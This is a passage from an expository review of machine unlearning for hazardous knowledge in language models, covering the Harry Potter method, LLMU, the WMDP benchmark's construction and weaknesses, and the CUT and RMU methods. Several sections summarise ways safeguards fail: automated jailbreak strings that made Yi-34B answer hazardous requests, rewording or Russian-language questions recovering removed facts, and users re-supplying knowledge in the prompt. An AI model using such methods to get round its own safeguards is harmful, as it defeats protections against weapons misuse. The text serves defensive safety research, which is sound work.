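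Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove knowledge of a whole fictional world from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, because of copyright concerns. They first considered gradient ascent on the text of the books, and explained why it works poorly. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" affects its knowledge of the novels less than its knowledge of the phrase "my name is", which it should keep. Most words in a novel pose the same problem, because predicting them requires knowledge of English rather than of the plot.

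They therefore asked what a model that had never read the books would predict at each point, and trained Llama 2 to predict that instead. They estimated it in two ways. First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, to see which words became more likely. Second, they had GPT-4 list distinctive terms with ordinary substitutes, about 1,500 in all. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". They ran the original model on the rewritten text and combined the two sets of scores:

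$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{rewritten}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{rewritten}}\right)$$

Each *v* holds one score for every token in the vocabulary, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The formula therefore lowers only the scores of tokens whose scores are higher in the copy trained on the books. The constant α was 5. Suppose "Ron" scores 2 on the rewritten text and 4 in the copy, while "Tom" scores 1 in both. "Ron" drops to 2 − 5 × 2 = −8, while "Tom" stays at 1 and becomes the training label.

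Fine-tuning on these labels took about one hour on a single graphics processor. The model's replies to 300 prompts were scored for how much they revealed about the books, and the score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. For example, when asked to name Harry Potter's two best friends, the model now named a talking cat and a dragon. None of its scores on seven general benchmarks fell by more than 2.6 percentage points.

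Eldan and Russinovich found that some knowledge remained, since the model still mentioned Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily brought back facts about the characters. These are only a few examples, but they show that the change did not carry over reliably to other ways of asking.

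The method also depended on conditions that hazardous knowledge doesn't meet. Eldan and Russinovich had the complete books, which are full of invented names with obvious substitutes, such as "Skyball." They doubted that the method would carry over easily to non-fiction and textbooks, which have fewer unique terms and more abstract ideas. It is hard to say what could replace the technical terms in a virology protocol, for example.

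Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, gave up on supplying a good replacement. Their method, later known as LLMU, needs only examples of what the model should stop saying. They used it against copyrighted text and false answers too, but its use against harmful replies comes closest to WMDP. Each training step combines three gradients:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla L_{\text{forget}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla L_{\text{random}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla L_{\text{normal}}$$

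The first term makes known harmful answers less likely. The second trains the model to answer harmful questions with unrelated text. The third keeps its predictions on ordinary questions close to those of the original model. The numbers ε set the balance between the three terms.

On Llama 2, the share of harmful replies fell from 54% to 1% for questions used in training and from 51.5% to 3% for new ones. Unlearning therefore extended beyond the examples to a general kind of behaviour, an important step towards unlearning a field from a sample. The examples also did not have to come from the model's original training data. However, the replies were mostly blank or nonsensical. Yao and colleagues accepted this because they preferred no answer to a false one, and they criticized the Harry Potter method for producing made-up answers.

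But they measured whether replies were harmful, which is weak evidence of what the model still knew, because a model that had learned to refuse would pass as easily as one that had lost the knowledge. When they replaced the random text with a fixed refusal in a smaller model, harmful replies fell as far as they did with gradient ascent alone.

### The argument for removing the knowledge

The case for hazard unlearning rests on the difference between those two models. It runs as follows:

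1. Users can get round a model's refusals.
2. A model that lacks the knowledge can't give it to anyone, whatever they type.
3. Removing the knowledge before the model goes into service therefore lowers the risk of misuse.

There is good evidence that users can get round refusals. In a small example from Li and colleagues, Yi-34B, an open-weight chat model, refused two hazardous requests, one about biology and one about cybersecurity. In fewer than 50 steps, an automated search then found strings of text that made the model comply when added to the requests.

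This is a reason to prefer unlearning only if unlearning removes the knowledge and is therefore harder to get around. The work of Patil and colleagues shows that it may not be. After they edited the weights to delete facts, rewording a question still recovered more than a quarter of them.

### Users can supply what is missing

Even a model that has truly lost the knowledge may be able to use it again, because language models can learn from the prompt, as Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnUnlearning*. In their example, a developer has removed the concept of a tiger, but the model still knows what a cat is and what "big" and "striped" mean. If a user explains that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can then reason about tigers. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" as well, and the model would no longer understand zebras.

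No improvement in unlearning would solve this problem, because it also affects a model that never saw the word "tiger" in training. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect filters to have limits too. They restrict their argument to removing dangerous abilities. Unlearning for privacy can still succeed, because its goal is only to stop a person's data from influencing the model. Barez and colleagues also consider privacy the more workable use, since it concerns specific, identifiable data.

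The tiger example is an illustration, not an experiment, and it makes the user's task look easier than it would often be. A tiger takes one line to define, but an expert field could take thousands of pages, and a user who can choose the right pages already knows a good deal. Removing precursor knowledge along with weapons knowledge increases what the user has to provide. The objection is therefore weakest for a novice with only a chat window, and much stronger for a trained scientist who lacks one piece of knowledge or for a model that can look up documents itself.

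### Knowledge may not be the bottleneck

A would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work. If lacking these is what stops most people, a less knowledgeable chatbot changes little. Li and colleagues answer this objection in defending their decision to test for knowledge, and their answer applies equally to removing it. They argue that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment easier to obtain in future. They also argue that some knowledge helps people get round controls on materials, so the bottlenecks are not independent, and that knowledge of more dangerous agents raises the expected number of casualties even if most attempts fail for other reasons.

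The second point is the strongest because it doesn't rely on a forecast. The third is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. None of them shows how much a language model adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere. In explaining why their biology questions were safe to publish, Li and colleagues note that several of the areas covered consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person could easily find online. Removing only that knowledge from a model would still leave it easy to find. The benefit has to come from removing harder knowledge along with it, or from depriving novices of a model's patient help in putting the information together.

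Novices are the main concern in policy too. A former US executive order on AI, which Cooper and colleagues quote, warned of models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to such weapons. Li and colleagues aim to raise that barrier, and present unlearning as one measure among several. Others include screening all orders for synthetic DNA and closing gaps in the regulation of dangerous pathogens, which would also work against people who don't use chatbots.

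### Full access for vetted users

Unlearning takes knowledge from defenders as well as attackers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose structured access, in which the provider keeps two versions of a model. Ordinary users get the unlearned version, while approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, can use the original under strict rules. OpenAI had already given some outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards, for red-teaming and experiments on biological misuse.

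The scheme depends on knowing who the users are. Li and colleagues compare this to the "Know Your Customer" problem in banking, where institutions have to check their clients' identities. A model provider would also have to judge users' intentions, and Li and colleagues leave open how to do that. A student or a volunteer who maintains free software may have as good a reason to ask as an employee of a large security company, but be harder to approve because no institution can vouch for them.

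Structured access also keeps the hazardous model in existence, so the provider has to protect it from theft and from approved users who abuse it. This is still less risky than offering the same model to everyone. In principle, structured access addresses the objection about defenders fairly well, but it makes security depend partly on how well users are vetted instead of on the model alone.

### Closed models only

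All of this assumes that the provider keeps control of the weights. Li and colleagues consider attackers who reach the model through an interface. These attackers can send it prompts, including jailbreaks, and may be able to fine-tune it through a service the provider runs.

Fine-tuning could put hazardous knowledge back, so the Center for AI Safety intends for the provider to apply unlearning after the customer fine-tunes the model and before the model answers any questions. This could erase part of what a vaccine company had just taught the model, which is another reason the scheme needs vetted access.

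Li and colleagues think that unlearning could still stop people from misusing an open-weight model exactly as released, but they leave the threat of retraining it out of their claims. (Their experiments nevertheless used open-weight models, since researchers can't alter weights that they don't have.)

Other work from the period applied stricter standards. Patil and colleagues included attackers who can read a model's weights and activations, because so many developers were publishing their models. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an intergovernmental review, adds that unlearning should ideally survive small amounts of fine-tuning and unfamiliar situations, such as questions in a foreign language, but that existing methods often fall short. Li and colleagues accept that if open-weight models become as capable as closed ones, their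 approach will not address the resulting risks.

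## WMDP as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Before WMDP, AI developers mostly kept their tests of hazardous knowledge private. Li and colleagues argued that outside researchers therefore couldn't use the tests to develop safeguards, and that each test covered only a few ways of causing harm. A model could do badly on one test and still be useful to an attacker who took another route.

WMDP is a proxy that tests one kind of knowledge to estimate another. Li and colleagues chose questions they considered safe to publish, and expected a model's score on them to rise and fall with its knowledge of weapons.

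### Precursors, neighbours and components

The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. A precursor is something a person would normally have to learn first. For example, research on making known viruses more transmissible comes before designing new ones, so Li and colleagues expected a model that had unlearned this research to lose much of its knowledge of how to design new viruses. A neighbour is close to the dangerous knowledge within the same topic. Questions about making or obtaining chemicals can be harmless or very dangerous, and the ones in the benchmark were written to be near the boundary between the two. A component is one part of the dangerous knowledge. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a way to spread, a trigger and a payload that does the damage, and a question about one of these doesn't describe the whole weapon. Some components also have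 defensive uses, so the questions focus on mainly offensive ones.

Questions about precursors and components of hazardous knowledge have some logical basis as a proxy, because a person who lacks a necessary part can't complete the whole. The case for questions about neighbouring knowledge is only statistical, since people who know one thing in a field tend to know related things. Both arguments fit people better than language models. A model might have memorized a laboratory protocol and still do badly on questions about the basics, which a student would need to understand to follow the protocol.

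Fact-editing datasets don't need such arguments, because a CounterFact record tests the edited fact itself. An edit should not change the model's answers about CounterFact's neighbouring facts, whereas a model that has unlearned hazardous knowledge should fail WMDP's questions about neighbouring knowledge.

Most earlier unlearning benchmarks were closer to CounterFact. According to Li and colleagues, they tested the removal of particular data samples or artificially chosen sets. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, contrasts WMDP with one of these benchmarks, TOFU. TOFU uses fictitious material, so researchers have to teach a model this material before removing it. Models already know much of what WMDP covers from their ordinary training, which makes WMDP more realistic.

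### From threat models to questions

WMDP began with a threat model for each field, which described the steps in an attack and what an attacker would need to know at each one. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions for these steps. The consortium behind the work had more than twenty members, including universities and companies.

The biology threat model starts with the idea for an attack, continues through a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results, and ends with release. It focuses on agents that could spread from person to person and cause a pandemic. The questions draw on the history of bioweapons, published research on enhanced pathogens, viral vectors, reverse genetics, ways of widening access to pathogens, and laboratory tests of a virus's properties. Li and colleagues added nothing on the release of pandemic agents beyond what the historical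 questions contain, because it was too sensitive, so the test has the least coverage of one of the stages where knowledge would be most dangerous.

The cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and preparing a way to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. About 62% of them concern the second stage. Li and colleagues emphasized it because it is often the hardest and can take years against a valuable target, while people with much less skill can use the finished tool. Many of these questions require the model to interpret program code or network data, which is closer to a skill than to a fact with a subject, a relation and an object.

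For chemistry, the stages are obtaining materials, making a compound, purifying and checking it, moving it undetected, and using it. Almost a third of the questions (127 of 408) test general knowledge about the materials and their properties, and a method that removed this knowledge could easily damage ordinary chemistry too. This helps explain why Li and colleagues measured chemistry knowledge but didn't try to remove it. They supplied forget sets only for biology and cybersecurity. The chemistry questions can still be used in unlearning experiments to check whether a method removes only the knowledge it targets.

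At least two experts from different organizations checked every question for quality. The team immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged whether each question in those fields was sensitive. Outside lawyers also helped the team check the dataset against American export controls, which cover arms and some civilian technology with military uses. The dataset cost more than $200,000 to develop, or at least $48 a question.

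Li and colleagues later reduced the number of questions:

| Field | First release | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |

Viral vectors had the largest cut in biology, from 345 questions to 228. Scores on the two versions are close but not interchangeable. Zephyr-7B, for instance, scored 65.5% on biology in the paper's first results and 63.7% in the later ones.

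Every question has the same form. Here is an invented one on a harmless subject:

> The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about baking.
>
> Why does bread dough rise more slowly in a cold kitchen?
>
> A. Cold flour can't absorb water
>
> B. Yeast produces carbon dioxide more slowly at low temperatures
>
> C. Salt becomes stronger in the cold
>
> D. Gluten forms only in warm dough
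>
> Answer:

As with MMLU, the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. The prompt contains no solved examples, and the model cannot work through the problem before answering.

### What the scores are supposed to imply

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. But a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. They suggest examining high-scoring models more closely, for instance by having biosecurity experts try to get dangerous help from them.

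A low WMDP score is reasonable evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge if the model has only had ordinary training. It is weaker evidence after unlearning, which can lower the score by suppressing knowledge that is still in the weights.

Another problem is that the biology forget set includes the scientific papers used to write the biology questions. Unlearning doesn't train on the questions themselves, so a model can't pass simply by learning to miss them. But a drop in the biology score is weaker evidence that the model has lost hazardous knowledge from other papers than it would be if the questions came from papers outside the forget set.

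### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues tested their proxy using 122 biology questions they had removed from the dataset because the questions contained sensitive information. They gave these private questions to Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B before and after unlearning with CUT, the predecessor of RMU. Both times, each model's accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones. Unlearning had therefore lowered performance on questions too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP was a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

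The drop in scores on the private questions is useful evidence, because the method might have affected only the milder material. If those scores had stayed high, the case for WMDP would have been much weaker.

However, the experiment is small. With 122 questions, a score near 65% has a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points, so the result rules out a large difference between public and private questions but not a moderate one. It also covers only biology and two models. More importantly, the private questions came from the same writing project as the public ones and had the same four-choice form, so any weakness in that form would affect both sets equally and would not show up as a difference in scores.

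When they announced the benchmark, Li and colleagues went further, writing that unlearning the public material removes what a model knows about the private questions. The experiment shows that the models stopped choosing the correct multiple-choice answers, which does not establish that the knowledge was removed.

### Getting the answer without the question

Some WMDP questions can be answered by guessing from the length of the options. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gives the right answer to 46% of the biology questions, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. The bread question above has the same flaw, since someone who has never baked could choose B for its length. Correct options are often longer, probably because question-writers take more care to make them precise.

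O'Brien and colleagues also gave three open-weight models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.81%. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. The researchers classified the 405 as open to shortcuts and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

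Memorization of the published test is unlikely to be the main reason. Llama 3.3 scored highest of the three, and its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

But choosing correctly without the question can still require knowledge. In the bread example, B is the only true statement among the four, so a baker could pick it without seeing the question. Many of the 405 questions may therefore test real knowledge, though in an odd way.

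Results from O'Brien and colleagues support this. They trained one model normally and another on data from which they had filtered texts related to biological threats. The normal model scored 73.3% on the shortcut questions and 43.2% on the others. The filtered model scored 56.8% and 33.9%. Filtering lowered the score by 16.5 points on the shortcut questions but only 9.3 on the supposedly better ones. If the shortcut questions depended only on clues such as length, filtering out biology should have made little difference to them.

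The simple length rule is stronger evidence against the test because it requires no biology. It also affects how to interpret a score after unlearning. The filtered model still scored 41.2% across all 1,273 questions, but models with filtered training scored at about chance on a version of the test that hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each complete answer. (This version uses 1,076 questions, since some make no sense without the list of options.) A model that has never learned most of the material can therefore score around 40% on the ordinary test by using clues in the options.

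So 25% is probably too low a target for unlearning that removes only knowledge. RMU brought Zephyr-7B down to 31.2%, which suggests it may also disturb the model's ability to use such clues. This is only a hint because the comparison is between different models, but it is more consistent with RMU scrambling activations than with it deleting facts.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered model did badly because it was unfamiliar with exam questions. They trained it and the normal model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained only about two points on the robust test, and the gap between them remained.

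*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that scores can also be too high when test questions resemble a model's training text. Li and colleagues accept that this is likely for biology, where many questions came from open-access papers. A model that has memorized a sentence may then do as well as one that understands the subject. They suggest writing new questions from papers published after a model's training ended. This would work for a while, but the questions would need replacing as new models came out.

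### Choosing an answer, writing one and doing the work

Even when a model uses no shortcuts, recognizing the right answer among four is easier than producing it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't test whether a model would usefully help someone planning an attack, and suggest that open-ended conversations may be a better test for future models.

Newer tests partly achieve this. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization where several WMDP authors worked, has developed tests in which each question has between four and ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no false ones. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so guessing is much less likely to succeed. Another of its tests, World-Class Biology, requires written answers to research problems.

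Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on these tests for Beam, the company's first open-weight model. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions, while human experts scored 21.1%. On World-Class Biology, Beam scored 37.9%, while biologists with doctorates averaged below 14%. Models thus outscore experts even on tests where guessing helps little or not at all, so their advantage can't come mainly from the multiple-choice format, although that format does make WMDP scores exaggerate what a model knows.

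WMDP-Bio covers some of the know-how needed to find out why an experiment has failed, but answering questions about troubleshooting is different from having the practical skill to do it. Li and colleagues give reasons for testing knowledge despite other bottlenecks, such as scarce equipment, but those reasons don't establish that a high-scoring model would make a novice much more capable.

In a small trial by Reflection AI, twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Ten could use only Beam and the other ten only Kimi K3, both open-weight models. An expert graded the plans against a list of necessary elements. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

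Both models had scored at least 60% on a SecureBio test about laboratory work with human pathogens, on which the median expert biologist scored below 31%. Most participants still made no progress, even on paper.

Lack of skill may not fully explain the failures. Some participants may have failed because Beam refused to help them, since it refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests in a separate test. Refusals are a less convincing explanation for Kimi K3, which refused at most 35.9%. The trial also had no group working without a model, and one success among ten people is hard to dismiss when the possible harm is so large. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but with so few participants, it is safer to say that high scores on knowledge tests didn't reliably turn into usable plans.

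### Current scores, and what a high one still measures

In 2024 the models that Li and colleagues tested scored as follows before any unlearning, in percent:

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 55.3 | 64.7 |

Biology was the easiest part of WMDP, and GPT-4's score on it left little room for later models to improve. Cybersecurity was much harder, perhaps because many of its questions involve reading code or data.

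The chemistry questions still separate models in late 2026. Reflection AI tested a range of current open-weight models on them, and scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. GLM-5.3 scored highest, followed by GLM-5.2 at 77.5% and Kimi K3 at 77%. Beam scored 62.4%, slightly below GPT-4's result from 2024. The scores probably understate what these models can do, because the test takes the most probable answer letter without letting the model reason first, and current models usually reason at length before answering.

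Reflection AI describes Beam's 62.4% as a sign of limited capability. The score is low compared with other current models, but well over twice what would be expected from guessing. The company also cautions that accuracy on this test doesn't demonstrate an ability to make or use chemical weapons. It relied on SecureBio's newer tests for biology and didn't report a WMDP-Bio score.

Other developers have kept WMDP alongside newer tests. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) gives it as an example of a benchmark to keep in line with the consensus among biosecurity experts. The company, now called SpaceXAI, still reports it in the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), in a section directly after one on the Virology Capabilities Test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another safety framework that presents WMDP as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and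 combines it with expert attempts to provoke harmful output. The review gave that framework no credit for having outsiders vet its testing methods.

A good reason to use WMDP with other tests is that small differences between models become hard to separate from noise as scores approach the top. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, with the best models' scores bunched together. The survey concludes that a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter but becomes less reliable for ranking.

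A WMDP score near the ceiling can therefore show that a model has much of the background knowledge covered by the questions, but not which of two high-scoring models would be more useful to an attacker. If nearly every strong model scores that high, the score is also not much use as the trigger for closer examination that Li and colleagues proposed. A low score from a capable model is now more informative, because the developer may have filtered the training data, applied unlearning or done something else to lower it.

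Saturation matters less for WMDP's other use, as a test of unlearning. That test measures the change in one model's score, and a score that starts at 80% can fall further than one that starts at 45%. *ICCU*, published in May 2026, still tests unlearning on the same 3,668 questions and uses MMLU to check what other knowledge the model has lost.

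## How RMU pushes activations toward a random vector

Li and colleagues released WMDP together with a method for lowering a model's score on it. The method was CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning) in the first release, in March 2024, and RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) in the conference version of July 2024. Both methods fine-tune a model so that hazardous text produces abnormal activations at one layer, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. CUT was meant to make the abnormal activations resemble those of a novice, whereas RMU pushes them toward a random vector with no intended meaning.

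### CUT and the novice direction

CUT started from the idea that one direction among a model's activations stands for how much it knows about a subject. To find that direction, Li and colleagues contrasted a novice in a hazardous topic with an expert in it. They took the topics from lists of keywords: the WMDP question categories for biology, and phrases such as "malware analysis" and "penetration testing" for cybersecurity. Subtracting the expert's activation from the novice's gives the direction

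$$u_{\text{CUT}} = h_{\text{novice}} - h_{\text{expert}}$$

Suppose the topic is baking and activations have only three numbers. If the expert prompt produces (2, 1, 0) and the novice prompt produces (1, 1, 2), subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gives (−1, 0, 2). Whatever the prompts share, such as their grammar and topic, should cancel out, as the second number does here, ideally leaving only the difference in expertise.

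CUT's loss had two parts. The forget part pushed the model's activations on hazardous text in the novice direction, and a coefficient *c* controlled how far. Li and colleagues set *c* to 50. The retain part kept activations on other text close to their original values. A weight α, set to 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B, balanced the two parts. If the idea was right, the later layers of a model processing a virology paper would receive activations that represented a novice's understanding of virology.

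There was reason to doubt this from the start, because a model playing a novice baker still has everything it learned about baking in its weights. The difference between the two prompts might therefore capture how novices sound in writing rather than an absence of knowledge.

### The length mattered, not the direction

In an appendix to the revised paper, Li and colleagues report that CUT's gains came from making the activations larger, not from the novice direction. They therefore replaced the direction computed from prompts with a random one.

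The published results show that the method still works when random numbers replace the novice direction, which suggests that the direction did not represent missing knowledge. Each cell below gives the score before and after unlearning. Scores are percentages except for MT-Bench, a conversation test that another model grades from 1 to 10.

| Model and method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
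|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 7.33 → 7.20 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 7.65 → 7.11 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |

CUT lowered Zephyr's hazard scores slightly more than RMU did, but RMU did less damage to Yi's general knowledge and conversation. The comparison isn't controlled, because Li and colleagues shortened the benchmark and changed *c* and α between the two tests. Still, it shows that an unlearning method can reach similar scores without any direction that represents ignorance.

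The change also shows that CUT's original success didn't come from finding where a model represents expertise and turning it down, though that was a natural conclusion from the first results. Fact editing had a similar problem of interpretation, since ROME can change a fact at a layer that causal tracing doesn't pick out.

### The two losses of RMU

RMU starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a record of the original activations, and training changes the other. RMU then creates a vector *u* by choosing each of its numbers at random between 0 and 1 and scaling the result to length 1. It uses the same *u* throughout training.

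Write $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ for the activation of token *t* at the chosen layer in the copy being trained, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ for the activation of the same token in the frozen copy. For a hazardous text $x_f$ with $n_f$ tokens, the forget loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u\rVert_2^2\right]$$

This is the squared distance between each token's activation and the target *cu*, averaged over the tokens and then over the forget set. Since *u* has length 1, the steering coefficient *c* is the length of the target.

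The retain loss measures how far activations on harmless text have drifted from the original:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Training minimizes the two together:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

Both losses depend on the model's activations, not on the next word of a text or the answer to a question. Gradient ascent, by contrast, penalizes a model for predicting particular words, and the Harry Potter method supplies different words to predict. RMU needs no labels, so its users can collect hazardous text without deciding what the model should say instead.

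Every hazardous token also has the same target. If training brought the forget loss to zero, the words "virus" and "the" would have identical activations at that layer whenever they occurred in a hazardous text. RMU therefore changes the length of the activations and also pulls different activations toward a single point. Li and colleagues emphasize the length, and suggest that later layers have difficulty processing such large activations. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) attributes the wrong and nonsensical answers to lower confidence in the model's choice of tokens.

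The choice of direction is also restricted, because every number in *u* is positive or zero, so all the possible directions lie in the same corner of the space. With thousands of dimensions, two vectors drawn this way have a cosine of about 0.75, or an angle of about 41 degrees. If the numbers could also be negative, two random directions would be almost at right angles. Repeating RMU with a new draw of *u* would therefore be a fairly weak test of whether the direction matters. CUT is a better comparison because its direction came from an entirely different source.

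### One step in numbers

In a model whose activations have three numbers, if *u* = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and *c* = 6.5, the target is *cu* = (3.9, 0, 5.2).

Suppose a word in a hazardous text currently has the activation (1, 2, −1). Its difference from the target is (−2.9, 2, −6.2), so the forget loss is

$$(-2.9)^2 + 2^2 + (-6.2)^2 = 8.41 + 4 + 38.44 = 50.85$$

In the same step, the program also processes a harmless passage. At the start of training, the two copies of the model produce the same activations, so the retain loss is zero. Suppose earlier steps have raised it to 0.01. With α = 1,200, the retain term adds 12 to the loss, for a total of 62.85.

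If the program could move the hazardous activation directly, a step of size 0.1 against the gradient would take it a fifth of the way to the target, to (1.58, 1.6, 0.24), and the forget loss would fall to 32.54. But the program can change only weights, and the same weights process the harmless passage. If a weight update that produced the same movement also raised the retain loss from 0.01 to 0.03, the retain term would grow from 12 to 36 and the total loss would rise to 68.54.

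Over many steps, training therefore favours weight changes that have a large effect on hazardous text and very little on the harmless passages. The finished model relies on weights that respond to whatever features distinguish the two collections of text, rather than on a switch or a list of banned words. Those features depend on how researchers chose the collections.

### The texts that define the target

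The biology forget set consists of research papers from PubMed. For the cybersecurity set, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for passages on the topics WMDP covers. They then had Mixtral-8x7B rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive content with enough technical detail to let a reader carry out an operation, and kept only passages that scored at least 9. This excluded general descriptions of hacking.

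Li and colleagues later applied unlearning to three models, including Mixtral. A model without the hazardous knowledge might have been poor at identifying passages that contained it, so anyone who builds a forget set this way needs access to a model that still has that knowledge.

They also built retain sets close to each subject. The biology set sampled papers from across general biology, leaving out those in the forget set and those that matched hazardous keywords. The cybersecurity set came from searches for topics such as databases, operating systems and web development. Sets like these would have been the obvious choice for training a model to separate dangerous knowledge from ordinary knowledge.

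Li and colleagues found that RMU worked best when the retain set had clearly different content from the forget set, "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge." So they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set for both subjects and published the unused retain sets for others to try.

A likely reason is that an ordinary virology paper and a hazardous one produce similar activations in the early layers. If one were in the retain set and the other in the forget set, the forget loss would pull those activations toward *cu* while the retain loss pulled them back. Wikitext mostly avoids this conflict, but it also provides little information about where virology becomes hazardous. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU can't precisely separate what to unlearn from what to keep when Wikitext is the retain set, and the unlearned model's lower scores in introductory virology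 and computer security support this.

To unlearn both fields, they alternated between them, updating the weights on biology, then on cybersecurity, and so on.

### Three layers out of the whole model

Li and colleagues compute both losses at a single layer, *l*, and change weights only in that layer and the two before it. Layers after *l* can't affect its activations, so RMU doesn't have to run or train them. This saves a lot of memory, which helps with a model as large as Yi-34B.

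RMU leaves the upper layers unchanged. According to Geva and colleagues, these layers extract the answer. They still perform the same computation, but on hazardous text their inputs are very different. Li and colleagues concede that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obfuscate knowledge more than it unlearns it.

*The WMDP Benchmark* chose RMU's layer by trial and error, without causal tracing, searching from the third layer (the first with two layers below it) to the last. Some fact editors have since chosen layers in much the same way.

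The other settings vary widely between models. Li and colleagues used a steering coefficient of 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for both Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, and a retain weight α of 1,200 for Zephyr, 350 for Yi and 1,600 for Mixtral.

These numbers are hard to compare directly. When the original activations are short relative to the target, the forget loss starts near *c*², which is about 42 for Zephyr and 90,000 for Yi. A retain weight of 350 therefore has much less influence at the start of training in Yi than 1,200 does in Zephyr, unless Yi's retain errors are also much larger. Activations differ in size between models and RMU has no rule for choosing these values, so anyone applying it to a new model has to search for suitable ones again.

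### What happened to the scores

RMU brought all three models close to the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP. Their MMLU scores fell by one or two percentage points.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1 | 7.33 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| with LLMU | 44.7 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 39.5 |
| with SCRUB | 51.2 | 1.43 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| with SSD | 40.7 | 5.48 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
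| with RMU | 57.1 | 7.10 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Yi-34B | 72.6 | 7.65 | 75.3 | 49.7 |
| with RMU | 70.6 | 7.59 | 30.7 | 29.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2 | 8.30 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| with RMU | 67.1 | 8.17 | 34.0 | 30.8 |

Guessing already scores 25%, so the percentage losses here are shares of each model's original score above that level. Zephyr started 38.7 points above chance in biology, and RMU removed 32.5 of them, or 84%. In cybersecurity, it removed 83%. On MMLU, Zephyr started 33.1 points above chance and lost one point, or 3%. Mixtral lost about 82% in biology, 79% in cybersecurity and 3% on MMLU.

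RMU also worked on larger models. Yi-34B has nearly five times as many weights as Zephyr and started with a higher biology score, but after RMU it scored slightly lower than Zephyr. All three models are small by the standards of late 2026, however, and Li and colleagues had to search for suitable settings for each one.

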